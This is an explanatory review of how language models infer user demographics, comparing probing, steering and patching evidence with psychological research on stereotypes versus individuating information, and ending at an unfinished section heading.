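# Whether language models model individual users or apply stereotypes

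## What it means for a language model to represent its user

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, can pick up signs of a user's age, gender, education or expertise from a few messages and adjust their answers to match, even when the user has mentioned none of these things. Researchers call this implicit personalization. It is less clear whether the model is tracking what that particular user says, wants, knows and believes, or applying an expectation about a social group, triggered by a word or a hobby.

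*Reading Between the Prompts* (Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández, 2025) describes a simple case. A scripted user tells Gemma 2 9B, a small chat model from Google, that he is a man, then asks about clothing design and other hobbies that people associate with women. The model's internal state shifts toward "woman", even though the user has already stated his gender. Interpreting this result requires knowing what an internal state is and how researchers can identify "woman" in it.

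### From a conversation to activations

A chat model receives the whole conversation so far as one long text, with markers that show who wrote what. Software cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes how these vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information from one token's position to another's, and a second part that works on each position separately. Each part reads from the vector, computes something, and adds the result to the vector rather than replacing it.

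The running sum at each position is called the residual stream. Elhage and colleagues compare it to a communication channel because it does no processing itself but lets every layer read what earlier layers added. Whatever a layer adds stays until another layer removes it. The stream is a vector of hundreds of numbers in small models and tens of thousands in large ones. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a probability for every possible next token. It generates the reply one token at a time.

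Activations are the numbers a language model computes as it processes text. A user representation is any part of those activations that carries information about the user. Researchers often measure at the last token of the conversation because attention can bring information from earlier messages together in that token's vector, such as "I am a man" from the opening message and "clothing design" from a recent one.

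### Reading and changing the activations

A linear probe is the standard tool for reading information about the user from a model's activations. The researcher collects conversations labeled with a user attribute, such as "man" or "woman", records the activation vector *h* from each, and fits a weight vector *w* and a constant *b* for each label. For a new conversation, the probe computes *w · h + b* for each label and picks the label with the highest score. If it is right far more often than chance, the activations contain information about gender that a weighted sum can extract.

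A high probe score is weaker evidence that a model represents its user than it seems. *How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) collects the known reasons: a flexible enough probe can learn the task itself, probes can score high even on networks with random weights, and a model need not use the information that a probe finds. Activations also cannot hold more information about the user than the conversation did, so a high score may only reflect how plainly the text revealed the answer.

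Probes trained on one kind of conversation can also fail on another. In *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained probes on 15,000 synthetic prompts that each opened with a cue about the user. On similar prompts, the probes scored 0.98 or 0.99 in macro-F1, which weights every group equally and has a maximum of 1. On real chats and adversarial prompts without planted cues, they scored only 0.39 to 0.43, while probes trained on that natural material reached about 0.7. Holmov and colleagues scored the probes on the natural material against the model's own multiple-choice answers about the user, because they wanted to know who the model takes the user to be, not who the user really is, and a probe can do well on one of these and badly on the other.

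To steer a model, the researcher chooses a direction *v*, for example the probe's weights for "woman", and adds a multiple of it to the residual stream while the model generates its reply, so that *h* becomes *h + αv*. If the replies change as though the user were a woman, the direction affects the model's behavior, which a probe score cannot establish. But almost any added vector changes some answers. When Holmov and colleagues added a random vector of the same size as their learned direction, it flipped 13% of Llama-3.1-8B's answers about the user and 27% of Qwen3-8B's. The learned direction flipped 78% on Llama, so the effect there is real, but it also flipped 37% of the answers about attributes they had not targeted. Replies also become unusable if the steering is too strong. When Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández kept raising the strength, the model eventually produced nothing except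 the name of the group.

Steering a model's behavior cleanly by adding a vector to its activations does not prove that the model uses the same representation without intervention. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) distinguishes control over behavior from the stronger claim that the added vector recreates a state the model computes by itself and uses in its later computation.

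Activation patching gets closer, because it uses activations that the model itself produced. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) explains the method with landmarks. An experimenter runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves its activations, then runs it on "The Colosseum is in" while overwriting one layer's activations with the saved ones. The experimenter checks whether the answer moves from Rome toward Paris, and repeats the test for the other layers. Copying activations from an intact run into a corrupted one tests whether they are sufficient to restore a behavior. Copying them in the other direction tests whether they are necessary to maintain it, and neither result implies the other.

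When patching is used to study how a model represents its user, the two prompts are two conversations. In *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models*, Yan, Wu and Le (2026) wrote matched dialogues with the same outline, differing only in whether they contained cues such as foods, hobbies or cultural references. They then used patching to find the layers through which these cues changed film recommendations. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that a patching result concerns only the difference between the two chosen prompts. This is a serious limit when studying users, because if one conversation mentions clothing design and the other a neutral hobby, the patch carries over the subject of clothing together with anything the model has inferred about gender. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical treatment of deep learning, lists this bundling of correlated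 variables among the main risks of patching, along with hybrid states that the model would never reach in ordinary use.

### The dashboard study and its critics

Later work often returns to an experiment in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2024). The team trained linear probes on the residual stream of LLaMa2Chat-13B, an open chat model from Meta, to predict users' age, gender, education and socioeconomic status. The training conversations came from language models playing users with given attributes. These probes were right 94% to 98% of the time. Steering the model along directions from a second set of probes changed its answers. The team also built a dashboard that displayed the model's estimate of the user beside the chat and let the user change it. With 19 real people, the estimates were right 78% of the time. Chen and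 colleagues concluded that the model has a "user model".

When most researchers say that a language model represents its user, they mean something weaker than it sounds. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) defines the user model as the inferences a language model makes about the user during their interaction, and traces such inferences to individual neurons. That definition includes crude guesses based on stereotypes.

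The probes may have picked up mostly crude guesses. Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández object that the role-played conversations conveyed the attributes mainly through stereotypes, because a language model that plays a woman talks about whatever language models associate with women. A probe trained on such data cannot separate the stereotype's effect from anything else the model has worked out. Garg later found that a classifier that only counted short runs of text in the conversations, with no access to the model's activations, reached 92% to 98% accuracy. All of the published reading scores lay within that classifier's margin of error. If the text alone yields 95%, a probe can score at most five points higher, which leaves little room to show that the model computed anything more. Garg concludes that these accuracies can neither establish nor rule out an internal representation of the user's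 attributes, which seems right.

This objection doesn't apply to the result with real people, since nobody scripted them. But 19 is a small sample, and people of different genders and ages tend to bring up different subjects, so a guess from subject matter alone could also beat chance. Results from larger collections of real conversations have been weaker. In *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics*, Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues (2026) probed Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B on tens of thousands of conversations whose users had reported their own demographics. The best macro-F1 scores were around 0.4 with all groups included and around 0.7 with only two equally common groups.

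### Three readings of the same shift

The shift toward "woman" in the clothing-design conversation has at least three explanations, and each predicts that the model will do something different next.

An apparent representation of the user may be topical association, in which the subject matter changes the output and the model infers nothing about the user. Text about sewing and fabric often mentions women, and a probe for "woman" may respond to that. The best evidence for this reading comes from the 2026 study by Neplenbroek and colleagues, who appended questions about salaries to existing conversations and compared the salaries Gemma recommended to different pairs of users.

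| Average difference in recommended salary | Same topic | Different topics |
|---|---|---|
| Same demographic group | $1,494 | $1,678 |
| Different groups | $1,508 | $1,681 |

Changing the topic of conversation adds about $180 to the gap between two users' recommended salaries, while changing a user's group adds at most $14. This pattern is evidence of topical association, in which the output depends mainly on the topic and very little on the user's group. Topical association can still produce unequal treatment. Younger users talk more about job searches, and these conversations lower the recommended salary, so younger users get slightly lower figures without the model representing anyone's age.

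A category prior is an expectation about a person drawn only from the social group they are assigned to, and a model that relies on it alone is doing stereotype lookup. On this reading, Gemma places the user among women and then expects of him whatever it expects of women. The sign of stereotype lookup is spillover, in which one cue changes the model's expectations about unrelated traits that go with the group, and contrary evidence about the person fails to change them back. Results from *PersonaMem-v2* (2025), a benchmark in which models must infer preferences that users only hint at, point this way. Frontier models of the time were right 48.9% of the time when a preference fitted a common stereotype, 41.6% when it was neutral and 33.0% when it contradicted a stereotype. This shows that the models use a prior, but not that they use nothing else, since a careful observer who starts from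 group averages and learns from evidence would also be slower to spot the exceptions.

In the most demanding sense, a language model represents its user if it has an individualized user model, a representation that changes with evidence about one person and predicts that person better than their group membership does. Such a representation would keep "man", add "designs clothes", and use both. It could start from a category prior, as long as the prior gives way to individuating information, meaning evidence about the particular person other than their group. The test is whether the language model's predictions about a person are more accurate than predictions from the group average, and keep improving as the person reveals more.

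The same interpretation need not hold for every attribute or every model, so any conclusion has to be specific to both. In the film experiment by Yan and colleagues, cues associated with Black users and with children shifted the recommendations of all five models tested, while cues associated with adults shifted those of two models and cues associated with White users shifted those of none. A single model might treat a stated profession as a fact about the user, guess the user's age from slang, and quote a higher salary because the conversation had been about luxury travel.

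Probing, steering and patching all need access to activations, so this evidence comes from open models of roughly 7 to 14 billion parameters, far weaker than the best commercial chatbots of late 2026. Tests of behavior can reach those too. Someone who has to judge a given model can start from how people combine stereotypes with evidence about an individual, which gives a standard of comparison, and then take the tests in this order:

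1. Check what the model infers about a user, and whether the user can correct it.
2. Give it a social category and personal evidence about someone, and see which weighs more in its judgment.
3. Reveal preferences and goals over several turns, and measure how it revises its picture.
4. Combine several attributes in one person, and see whether it treats them as more than a stack of groups.
5. Have it answer as a particular real person, from demographics, questionnaires or interviews, and compare the answers with that person's own.
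6. Check those answers against the model's default and the group's typical answers, either of which can pass for knowledge of the individual.
7. Test whether it tracks what the user knows and falsely believes, the ability at issue in claims that models have a theory of mind.
8. Look inside for the mechanism that keeps track of those beliefs.
9. Confirm that the identity it encodes affects its answers at all.

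## How people combine stereotypes with evidence about an individual

Since the 1970s, psychologists have studied how people judge someone when they know both the person's social group and something about the person. *Testing Impression Formation from a Bayesian Perspective* (Solanki, 2024) describes a typical experiment. Participants learn that Tom is German and that he procrastinates and often fails to finish his work on time. They then rate how industrious he is. The higher the rating, the more weight they are giving to the stereotype that Germans are industrious. Psychologists have developed rival theories of how people weigh the two kinds of information. They have also had to work out how much each kind should count, and anyone testing a language model needs to do the same.

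### From category to person

According to Fiske and Neuberg (1990), in *A Continuum of Impression Formation, from Category-Based to Individuating Processes*, the ways people form impressions lie along a continuum, depending on how far they use the particular attributes of the person they are judging. A perceiver starts at the category end and may go through these stages:

1. **Initial categorization.** The perceiver places the person in a group almost at once, from a cue such as skin color, clothing or a job title. If the person is of no interest, the process ends here.
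2. **Attention to attributes.** If the person matters to the perceiver, the perceiver looks at what else there is to know.
3. **Confirmatory categorization.** The perceiver checks whether these attributes fit the category. If they fit, or are uninformative, the stereotype supplies the impression.
4. **Recategorization.** If they clash with the category, the perceiver looks for a better one, such as a subtype ("businesswoman" instead of "woman") or a similar person they already know.
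5. **Piecemeal integration.** If no category fits, the perceiver weighs the attributes one by one, and the original category counts as one attribute among the rest.

Motivation, like poor fit, moves a perceiver along this sequence. A student who can win a prize only together with a stranger has a reason to judge the stranger accurately, and so pays more attention to details that the category doesn't explain. In this model, motivation works through attention and interpretation, so a perceiver who wants to be accurate but is too distracted to look at the evidence still relies mostly on the category. *Re-examining dominance of categories in impression formation* (2018) spells out the model's prediction that category information will generally have more influence than other information.

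Marilynn Brewer's 1988 dual-process model proposes two distinct kinds of processing, whereas Fiske and Neuberg see differences of degree. As Solanki explains it, perceivers with little personal involvement work top-down, from the category to the person, while those who are personally involved work bottom-up, from the person's own attributes. The initial category-based impression also makes it easier for perceivers to absorb information that fits the category than information that doesn't.

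In 1996, Ziva Kunda and Paul Thagard argued that categories have no priority at all. In their parallel-constraint-satisfaction model, which they explain in *Making Sense of People* (1997), stereotypes, traits and behaviors are all nodes in one network. Positive links connect concepts that go together, and negative links connect those that conflict. The observed facts receive strong activation, which spreads along the links. All nodes update at the same time, over many cycles, until their activations settle. The concepts whose activation ends up above a threshold make up the impression.

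One model of impression formation offers an explanation for the finding that people interpret the same push as violent when a Black person does it and as playful when a White person does it. In the model, "pushed someone" activates both "violent push" and "jovial shove", which inhibit each other. If the pusher is Black, the stereotype also activates "aggressive", which supports "violent push" and suppresses "jovial shove". If the pusher is White, "aggressive" gets no support from a stereotype.

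In a simplified version with invented numbers, the nodes for observed facts stay at an activation of 1 and all other nodes start at 0. At each update, a node gains 0.2 times the activation of every node that supports it and loses 0.2 times the activation of every node that conflicts with it.

| Update | "Violent push", Black pusher | "Jovial shove", Black pusher | Either reading, White pusher |
|---|---|---|---|
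| 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.32 | 0.36 |
| 3 | 0.62 | 0.36 | 0.49 |

After one update the two readings are equally active even for the Black pusher, because activation from the stereotype has only just reached "aggressive". On the second update, "violent push" gains 0.2 from the observed push and 0.04 from "aggressive", and loses 0.04 from inhibition by "jovial shove". The gap then widens because the stronger reading suppresses the weaker one. The full model keeps activations between fixed limits, so the gap eventually stops growing.

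In the same network, evidence about the individual is another observed fact. In an experiment by Kunda, Sinclair and Griffin, participants read about a construction worker or an accountant who had failed to react to an insult. They rated the two men as equally unaggressive, although people stereotype construction workers as the more aggressive group. But they still thought the construction worker more likely to punch or curse. Thagard and Kunda argue that the behavior cancels "aggressive" but not "working class", which has its own links to punching and cursing. The serial models of Brewer and of Fiske and Neuberg do not explain why the stereotype affects one judgment but not the other. A test that asked a language model only how aggressive the man is would miss the stereotype's effect on predictions of punching or cursing.

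### How much evidence displaces a stereotype

The best-known experiment on this question is by Locksley, Borgida, Brekke and Hepburn (1980). As Solanki describes it, participants judged how likely a man or a woman was to be assertive. Some knew only the person's sex, some also read about an uninformative behavior, such as buying a book, and others read about an informative one, such as complaining to a store manager. Participants rated the man as more likely to be assertive when they knew only the person's sex, and they still relied on sex when the behavior was uninformative. When the behavior was informative, they rated the man and the woman the same.

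Locksley and colleagues took participants' reliance on individual evidence as a sign of base-rate neglect, the error of ignoring how common a trait is in a group when specific information about a person is available. If participants believed that men are more often assertive than women, they should still have given some weight to a man's sex.

Rasinski and colleagues replied in 1985 that researchers cannot diagnose this error without first measuring what each participant believes. They repeated the experiment, asked participants for their own estimates, and applied Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating probabilities on evidence, to those estimates. Participants again rated men and women as equally assertive after learning of a behavior that suggested assertiveness. But they considered the behavior stronger evidence of assertiveness in a woman than in a man, and they revised their stereotype-based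 judgments less than the theorem required, so they had not discarded the stereotype.

Equal ratings can therefore hide the use of a stereotype. Suppose a participant thinks that 50% of men and 40% of women are assertive. If complaining to a manager is three times as common among assertive men as among other men, the probability that a man who complains is assertive rises to 75%. If it is 4.5 times as common among assertive women as among other women, the probability for a woman who complains also rises to 75%. The participant took sex into account twice, in opposite directions, and the effects canceled out.

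Solanki applied the same theorem to individual targets in two experiments with 1,130 participants. One item told participants that Tom is Asian and got an A in math in college, and asked how likely it was that Tom is smart. Other questions measured the terms on the right of this equation, where the vertical bar means "given":

*p(trait | behavior, group) = p(trait | group) × p(behavior | trait, group) / p(behavior | group)*

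Participants' direct judgments matched the calculated ones better when they knew both the group and the behavior than when they knew only the group. But Solanki measured the match by correlation, which can be high even if every judgment is too extreme or too cautious. It also matters for language models that the equation gives the same result whether the group or the behavior supplies the starting estimate. A perceiver should therefore reach the same judgment whether they learn someone's group first or last.

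Across many studies, evidence about an individual affects the judgments people state much more than stereotypes do. Rubinstein and Jussim (2025), in *How and When Do Individuating Information and Social Category Information Influence Implicit Judgments...*, cite Kunda and Thagard's 1996 meta-analysis. Highly relevant information about the individual had an average effect of 0.71, measured as a correlation, even when participants also knew the person's group. The group had an average effect of only 0.25, even when participants knew nothing else about the person. This is evidence against the idea that categories dominate. But the experimenters usually chose to present behavior that bore directly on the trait being judged, so part of the difference comes from comparing strong evidence with weak stereotypes.

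### Mixed results on implicit measures

What people say about someone may differ from what they associate with that person. Most research on this uses the Implicit Association Test, in which participants sort names, pictures and words as fast as they can. If they are faster when "Elizabeth" and "nurse" share a key than when "Elizabeth" and "doctor" do, researchers infer an automatic association. The *D* score is the difference in average response time between the two pairings, divided by the standard deviation of the participant's response times. A positive score indicates an association consistent with the stereotype, a score around zero indicates no bias, and a negative score indicates the opposite association.

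*D* scores sometimes follow the facts about a person completely. In *Perceived controllability of group membership does not moderate individuating information effects* (Rubinstein, Jussim and colleagues, 2024), participants read about a heavier man and a thinner man. Some also learned that the heavier man was highly motivated and the thinner one lazy. The average score was −0.36 with this information and −0.08, not distinguishable from zero, without it. This is a weak test because there was no bias to begin with. Two other experiments in the series did start with a stereotype-consistent bias, and their scores moved from 0.14 to −0.21 and from 0.12 to −0.35.

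Other experiments found more resistance to facts about individuals. In *The base rate principle and the fairness principle*, participants' explicit beliefs about a man and a woman followed counterstereotypic facts about who held which job, but their implicit beliefs still followed the gender stereotype. When both people were men, the implicit beliefs followed the facts too, so the measure could respond to facts, and gender must have been what prevented this in the first case. The same control would be useful with a linear probe. If the probe's reading follows the facts about two men but not about a man and a woman, gender is the likely cause. The paper describes implicit beliefs as relatively impervious to such facts, though Rubinstein and colleagues count the result as a partial influence of the category.

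Part of the disagreement comes from what the tests measure. Rubinstein and Jussim conclude that evidence about a person generally shifts implicit stereotypes, which are beliefs about traits, but has little or no effect on implicit attitudes, which are positive or negative feelings. They describe 23 studies in which Navon and colleagues measured attitudes to pairs of celebrities. In nearly all of them, participants said they preferred the celebrity from the stigmatized group, but in 13 their response times favored the other celebrity. More relevant evidence reduces the influence of the category, and visible signs of group membership increase it.

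Individual evidence also has a weaker effect on implicit than on explicit judgments. In one experiment, participants compared a strong and a weak college applicant of the same race. Their implicit judgments of the two applicants differed by 1.0 standard deviation, and their explicit ratings by 2.3 to 3.7. Rubinstein and Jussim warn against reading too much into such gaps, because the response times used to measure implicit judgments are noisy, which makes effects look smaller, and because people may give the explicit answer they think the experimenter wants.

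Language models pose a similar problem because a model's output about a user can be correct while its activations are skewed toward the stereotype. Neither a *D* score nor a probe score measures how much the association affects a decision.

### The best estimate from a group and a score

Educational testing offers a precise rule for combining group and individual information when the individual information is noisy. Truman Kelley's formula, which Brennan (2012) discusses in *Regressed Score Estimates and Inconsistencies with Classical Test Theory*, is:

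*best estimate = (1 − r) × group mean + r × individual score*

Here *r* is the reliability of the score, the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between people rather than noise. If *r* is 0, the score is pure noise and the best estimate for everyone in the group is the group mean. If *r* is 1, the score is exact and the group mean doesn't affect the estimate. In between, the formula pulls each score toward the group mean, which statisticians call shrinkage.

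Suppose two people each score 60 on a test with a reliability of 0.8. One belongs to a group that averages 50, the other to a group that averages 46.

- First person: 0.2 × 50 + 0.8 × 60 = **58**
- Second person: 0.2 × 46 + 0.8 × 60 = **57.2**

The 4-point difference between the groups has shrunk to 0.8 points. In general, for two people with the same score, the remaining gap is (1 − *r*) times the difference between the group means.

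More evidence raises the reliability and shrinks the gap further. If one message from a user has reliability *r*, the average of *n* equally informative messages with independent errors has reliability *nr* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*). With a reliability of 0.3 for a single message, the 4-point gap should shrink like this:

| Messages | Reliability | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 4.00 |
| 1 | 0.30 | 2.80 |
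| 3 | 0.56 | 1.75 |
| 10 | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| 30 | 0.93 | 0.29 |

Real messages overlap in content, so the gap would usually close more slowly.

The formula's estimates are more accurate on average than the raw scores. With a reliability of 0.8, the variance of the errors is 20% smaller. But Brennan points out that the estimates are biased for individuals, because people who are truly far above their group's average tend to get estimates that are too low. Using separate group means can also change how people rank. If the second person had scored 60.5, their estimate would be 57.6, still below the 58 estimated for the person who scored 60. An employer might reasonably refuse to rank applicants this way, and the law might forbid it. The formula is a standard for prediction and doesn't settle whether a prediction may affect how someone is treated.

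Brennan also objects that the formula gives several estimates for anyone who belongs to several groups. If someone is a woman, an engineer and a retiree, the formula does not determine which group's mean to use. A tester has to choose the group in advance or measure the average for people who share all three attributes.

The formula also assumes that the group means are right. If a perceiver wrongly believes the second group averages 40, the estimate for the person who scored 60 falls from 57.2 to 56, and the extra 1.2-point drop is an error. In *Stereotypes and Person Perception*, Jussim defends using accurate stereotypes when better evidence is lacking. The chapter describes a study by Brodt and Ross in which students saw photographs of residents of a "preppie" or a "hippie" dormitory and predicted their preferences. Predictions that agreed with the dormitory's reputation were right 66%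 of the time, and predictions that went against it were right 43% of the time. This supports using a group average when there is little other evidence, but it does not show that stereotypes in general are accurate, since both residents and outsiders could see what these two dormitories were like. Jussim argues that clear and relevant evidence about the person should usually replace the stereotype, while ambiguous evidence should be combined with it.

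### What to expect of a language model

A language model can reasonably use a prior about a person's group if the task is prediction, the prior is accurate, and the model has no other information about the person. It should rely less on that prior as evidence about the person accumulates. A test should therefore vary how reliable the evidence is and check that the group's effect on predictions shrinks as reliability rises, which a single measurement can't show. The effect should be zero only if the evidence is perfect or the groups don't differ.

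A shrinking group effect is not enough either, because a model that gives everyone the same answer has no group effect at all. The personal evidence has to vary as well. With the same group means of 50 and 46 and a reliability of 0.8, different strategies leave different traces:

| Strategy | Gap between groups, both people scoring 60 | Gap between scores of 60 and 50, same group |
|---|---|---|
| Stereotype lookup | 4 | 0 |
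| Same answer for everyone | 0 | 0 |
| Individual score only | 0 | 10 |
| Best estimate | 0.8 | 8 |

A tester rarely knows the reliability of a chat message as exactly as that of an exam, but can still rank pieces of evidence by how well they predict the outcome in data about real people, and check whether the model's answers follow that ranking. This design is easiest to use when the model judges people described in a prompt, because the tester controls all the evidence. Testing how a model updates what it infers about a user over several turns is harder, because the user's messages carry information about both the user's group and the user as an individual.

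The formula applies to any predictor, human or machine, but the psychological theories carry over less well to language models. People may start with categories partly because of how they see. *The perceptual determinants of person construal* (Cloutier, Mason and Macrae) found that people extract category information from faces more efficiently than information about identity. A text-only model receives no faces, and it may process a user's detailed account of a problem long before any sign of age or gender, so there is no reason to assume that its processing starts with a category.

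People and language models differ more in motivation and effort. In the theories of Brewer and of Fiske and Neuberg, people fall back on categories because looking closely at an individual takes effort, which they make when the person matters to them. A standard language model does roughly the same amount of computation for each token, whoever the user is. Telling it that accuracy is important may change its answer, but that would be a response to the prompt's wording, not evidence of a motive. The nearest parallel to effort is a model writing out its reasoning before answering, which lets it use more computation on a hard case. Comparing its answers with and without that reasoning would show whether the extra computation reduces the group effect.

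Attention in a transformer also differs from human attention, which is scarce. Each layer can draw on every earlier message at once, so if a model's response doesn't reflect a user's stated profession, the reason is not the limited attention that might make a busy person miss it. The closer analogy is Kunda and Thagard's network, in which all the information acts together and the strength of the links decides the outcome. Thagard and Kunda limit it to automatic impressions, which people form with little effort or intention, and leave deliberate correction to other processes.

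A language model also learns its associations mostly from what people write. *Linguistic stereotyping in natural language* (Beukeboom, 2025) reviews evidence that people describe behavior that fits a stereotype more abstractly, as a lasting trait, and behavior that contradicts it more concretely, as a single event. A model trained on such text could learn to treat exceptions as one-off incidents and give them too little weight. Later training may work against this by rewarding answers that avoid any appearance of bias. The resulting model might rate the construction worker and the accountant as equally aggressive when asked directly, but still write a story in which the construction worker throws the punch.

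## Checking what a model infers about a user and whether the user can correct it

The simplest test of what a model infers about its user has two steps. The tester gives the model a conversation full of hints associated with a group and checks whether the model infers that the user belongs to it. The tester then repeats the conversation with a user who has stated a different identity, and checks whether the model relies on the stated identity or the hints. Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández ran both steps on a large scale in the experiment that includes the man who asks about clothing design.

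### Four kinds of conversation

The team collected 404 foods, drinks, hobbies and character traits associated with particular ages, genders, races or income levels. Most came from social science articles that described them either as stereotypes of a group or as things its members really prefer, so some of the items are fair evidence about a user. Each simulated conversation starts with an introduction, followed by six rounds in which the user asks for advice about one item at a time.

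| Introduction | Items in the six rounds | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Mentions no group | Neutral, such as bread or watching movies | What do the measurements show when there is nothing to infer? |
| Mentions no group | Stereotypical of one group | Does the model infer the group? |
| States a group | Neutral | Does the model retain the statement? |
| States a group | Stereotypical of a different group | Do the cues override the statement? |

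The design has 250 conversations for each combination of groups, or 14,000 in total. The team ran them on Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B, a small model with public training data. They used four methods to measure what each model inferred about the user.

For the first two measurements, the team temporarily added the sentence "I think the gender of this user is" to the conversation. They then classified the model's activations with a linear probe. They had trained the probe only on introductions, so its training data contained no stereotypes, and had included a "no information" class for greetings that mention no group. They also measured surprisal, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to a word. If "woman" has a lower surprisal than the words for other genders, the model assigns "woman" a higher probability.

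The other two measurements use the model's answers. For one, the team asked the model directly, "What is my gender?" For the other, they asked questions whose answers depend on the user's gender, such as what to wear to a black-tie wedding, and counted the answers that mentioned only one group.

### What the models inferred

When the user stated no identity, cues had large effects on some of the measurements. These are the results after six rounds, with the figure for neutral conversations in parentheses:

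| Cues suggest | Gemma, probe | Gemma, indirect answers | Llama, probe | Llama, indirect answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 98.8% (7.4%) | 0.2% (0%) | 24.6% (0%) | 25.8% (2.1%) |
| Hispanic | 89.0% (0%) | 1.1% (0%) | 53.8% (0%) | 34.3% (0%) |
| Female | 92.6% (35.6%) | 40.2% (20.4%) | 20.0% (0.1%) | 20.9% (18.2%) |

When asked directly "What is my race?", the models named the suggested group in at most about 2% of answers, and usually in none. A tester who relied on that question would conclude that the models had inferred nothing.

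Which model looks worse also depends on whether it is tested with the probe or the indirect questions. After Asian cues, Gemma's probe reads "Asian" in nearly every conversation, but Gemma almost never mentions it. Llama's probe gives that reading in only a quarter of conversations, and Llama mentions it at about the same rate. In one case, Llama wrote a story in which the user attends a festival with Korean street food and K-pop. Gemma's rate of mentions may be low partly because the scoring searched for names of groups and would have missed a reference to Lunar New Year.

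The neutral conversations show that the probe's reading for any single conversation means little. After six rounds about things like bread and water, Gemma's probe labels every user a child and assigns about 96% of users a gender, though nothing in those conversations supports either reading. The team trained the probe on greetings, and a long chat differs from a greeting in many ways besides what it reveals about the user. By the sixth round, only the difference between cued and neutral conversations is informative. That difference is 91 percentage points for Asian cues and 57 for female ones, so the effect of the cues is real.

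### When the user has already stated an identity

A stated identity usually reduces the effect of the cues, but by very different amounts. These are probe readings from the last round:

| Model | User stated | Cues suggest | Probe reads stated group | Probe reads suggested group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | Man | Woman | 55.8% | 41.4% |
| Gemma | Black | Hispanic | 23.9% | 74.2% |
| Llama | Woman | Man | 55.0% | 38.6% |
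| Llama | Black | Asian | 99.0% | 1.0% |
| Llama | White | Asian | 43.1% | 54.2% |
| OLMo | Woman | Man | 1.9% | 6.4% |

Llama's probe assigns the wrong gender up to 38.6% of the time. OLMo's probe recovers "woman" in only about 9% of conversations even after neutral items, so it had mostly stopped detecting the statement without any stereotype to override it.

A model can still retrieve what a user has said even when a probe reading is wrong. In the conversations that produced the 38.6% figure, Llama answered the direct question correctly 97.6% of the time and never said "male". The skewed activations had only a small effect on its indirect answers, which mentioned only men in 6.1% of cases, about 3 points more than after neutral items. Gemma's answers changed more. When cues clashed with a stated gender, between 7.8% and 26.3% of its indirect answers mentioned only the gender that the cues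 suggested, and the rate was highest for non-binary users.

The team also tried to correct what the model inferred about the user by steering ten of the later layers toward the stated group. For men with stereotypically female interests, steering raised the share of Gemma's conversations in which "man" had the lowest surprisal from 51.2% to 100%. The share of indirect answers that mentioned only men rose from 46.4% to 81.4%. Direct answers barely improved, from 7.2% to 10.4% correct, because Gemma seldom gives a user's gender when asked.

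Correcting the group a model infers for a user requires someone to know the right group in advance. It also makes the group more prominent in the replies, and a man who mentions his gender in passing may not want that. If he wants advice about clothing design, replacing "woman" with "man" does not help the model answer his question.

When the user had stated nothing, the team steered toward "no information", which mostly failed. After Hispanic cues, Llama mentioned that group in 42.0% of indirect answers with steering and 34.3% without it. This is probably because the probe learned "no information" from bare greetings. Its weights would then point toward conversations without an introduction, and steering along them would not necessarily remove an inference the model had drawn from later messages.

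### When the cues should win

It can be reasonable for a model to be swayed by cues. A user's statement and a user's interests are both evidence of the user's gender, and Bayes' theorem shows how to combine them, most easily as odds. The initial odds that the user is a woman are multiplied by the strength of each cue, which is how many times as common it is among women as among men. The result is then divided by the strength of the statement "I am a man", which is how many times as common that statement is among men as among women.

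Suppose men and women are equally likely to start the conversation, and the user shows six independent cues, each five times as common among women as among men. Together the cues favor "woman" by 5⁶, or 15,625 to 1. The user then says they are a man. If 99% of men and 1% of women would say this, the statement favors "man" by 99 to 1. The final odds are 15,625 / 99, or about 158 to 1 in favor of "woman", so a perfectly rational observer would disbelieve the user.

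The result reverses with weaker cues and a more reliable statement. Six cues that are each twice as common among women favor "woman" by 64 to 1, and a statement that is 99.9% reliable favors "man" by 999 to 1. The probability that the user is a woman is then about 6%.

| Cues so far | 5-to-1 cues, 99% reliable statement | 2-to-1 cues, 99.9% reliable statement |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.8% | 0.2% |
| 3 | 55.8% | 0.8% |
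| 6 | 99.4% | 6.0% |

The strength of the cues matters so much because their effects multiply. Six cues outweigh a 99% reliable statement if each is more than about 2.15 times as common among women as among men. If the statement is 99.9% reliable, that threshold rises to about 3.16.

The calculation also assumes that the cues are independent, but interests rarely are. A man who designs clothes is more likely than other men to sew and to follow fashion, so the second and third hobbies add less information than the first. If six 5-to-1 cues carry only as much information as two independent ones, they favor "woman" by 25 to 1, and the probability that the user is a woman despite a 99% reliable statement that he is a man falls from 99.4% to 20%.

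A model should place high trust in a user's statement of their gender. Few people have a reason to misstate it before asking a chatbot about hobbies, and the gender they state is usually the one the model is supposed to get right. Some doubt remains because users joke, play roles and share accounts. But statements such as "I am a man" are probably more than 99% reliable, and real interests are probably weaker evidence of gender, with a likelihood ratio below 5 to 1, so a model should normally believe the user.

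Nobody has measured how strong the 404 items are as evidence, so the experiment cannot show whether any particular override was irrational. But some results are hard to explain as a weighing of evidence. When a user has said "I'm a white person" and then asks only about neutral items, Llama's probe still classifies the user as Asian in about 25% of conversations. With no evidence against the statement, that figure should be close to zero. Asian cues override "White" in 54.2% of conversations but "Black" in only 1.0%. Both figures could be rational only if people who call themselves White were far less reliable about it than people who call themselves Black.

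A better test would vary the evidence. The tester could use items whose frequency in each group is known from surveys and vary the number of items from one to six. The tester could also make the statement more or less credible, for example by placing it in a piece of fiction. A model that weighs evidence should produce curves like the columns in the table above.

### Real conversations contain weaker cues

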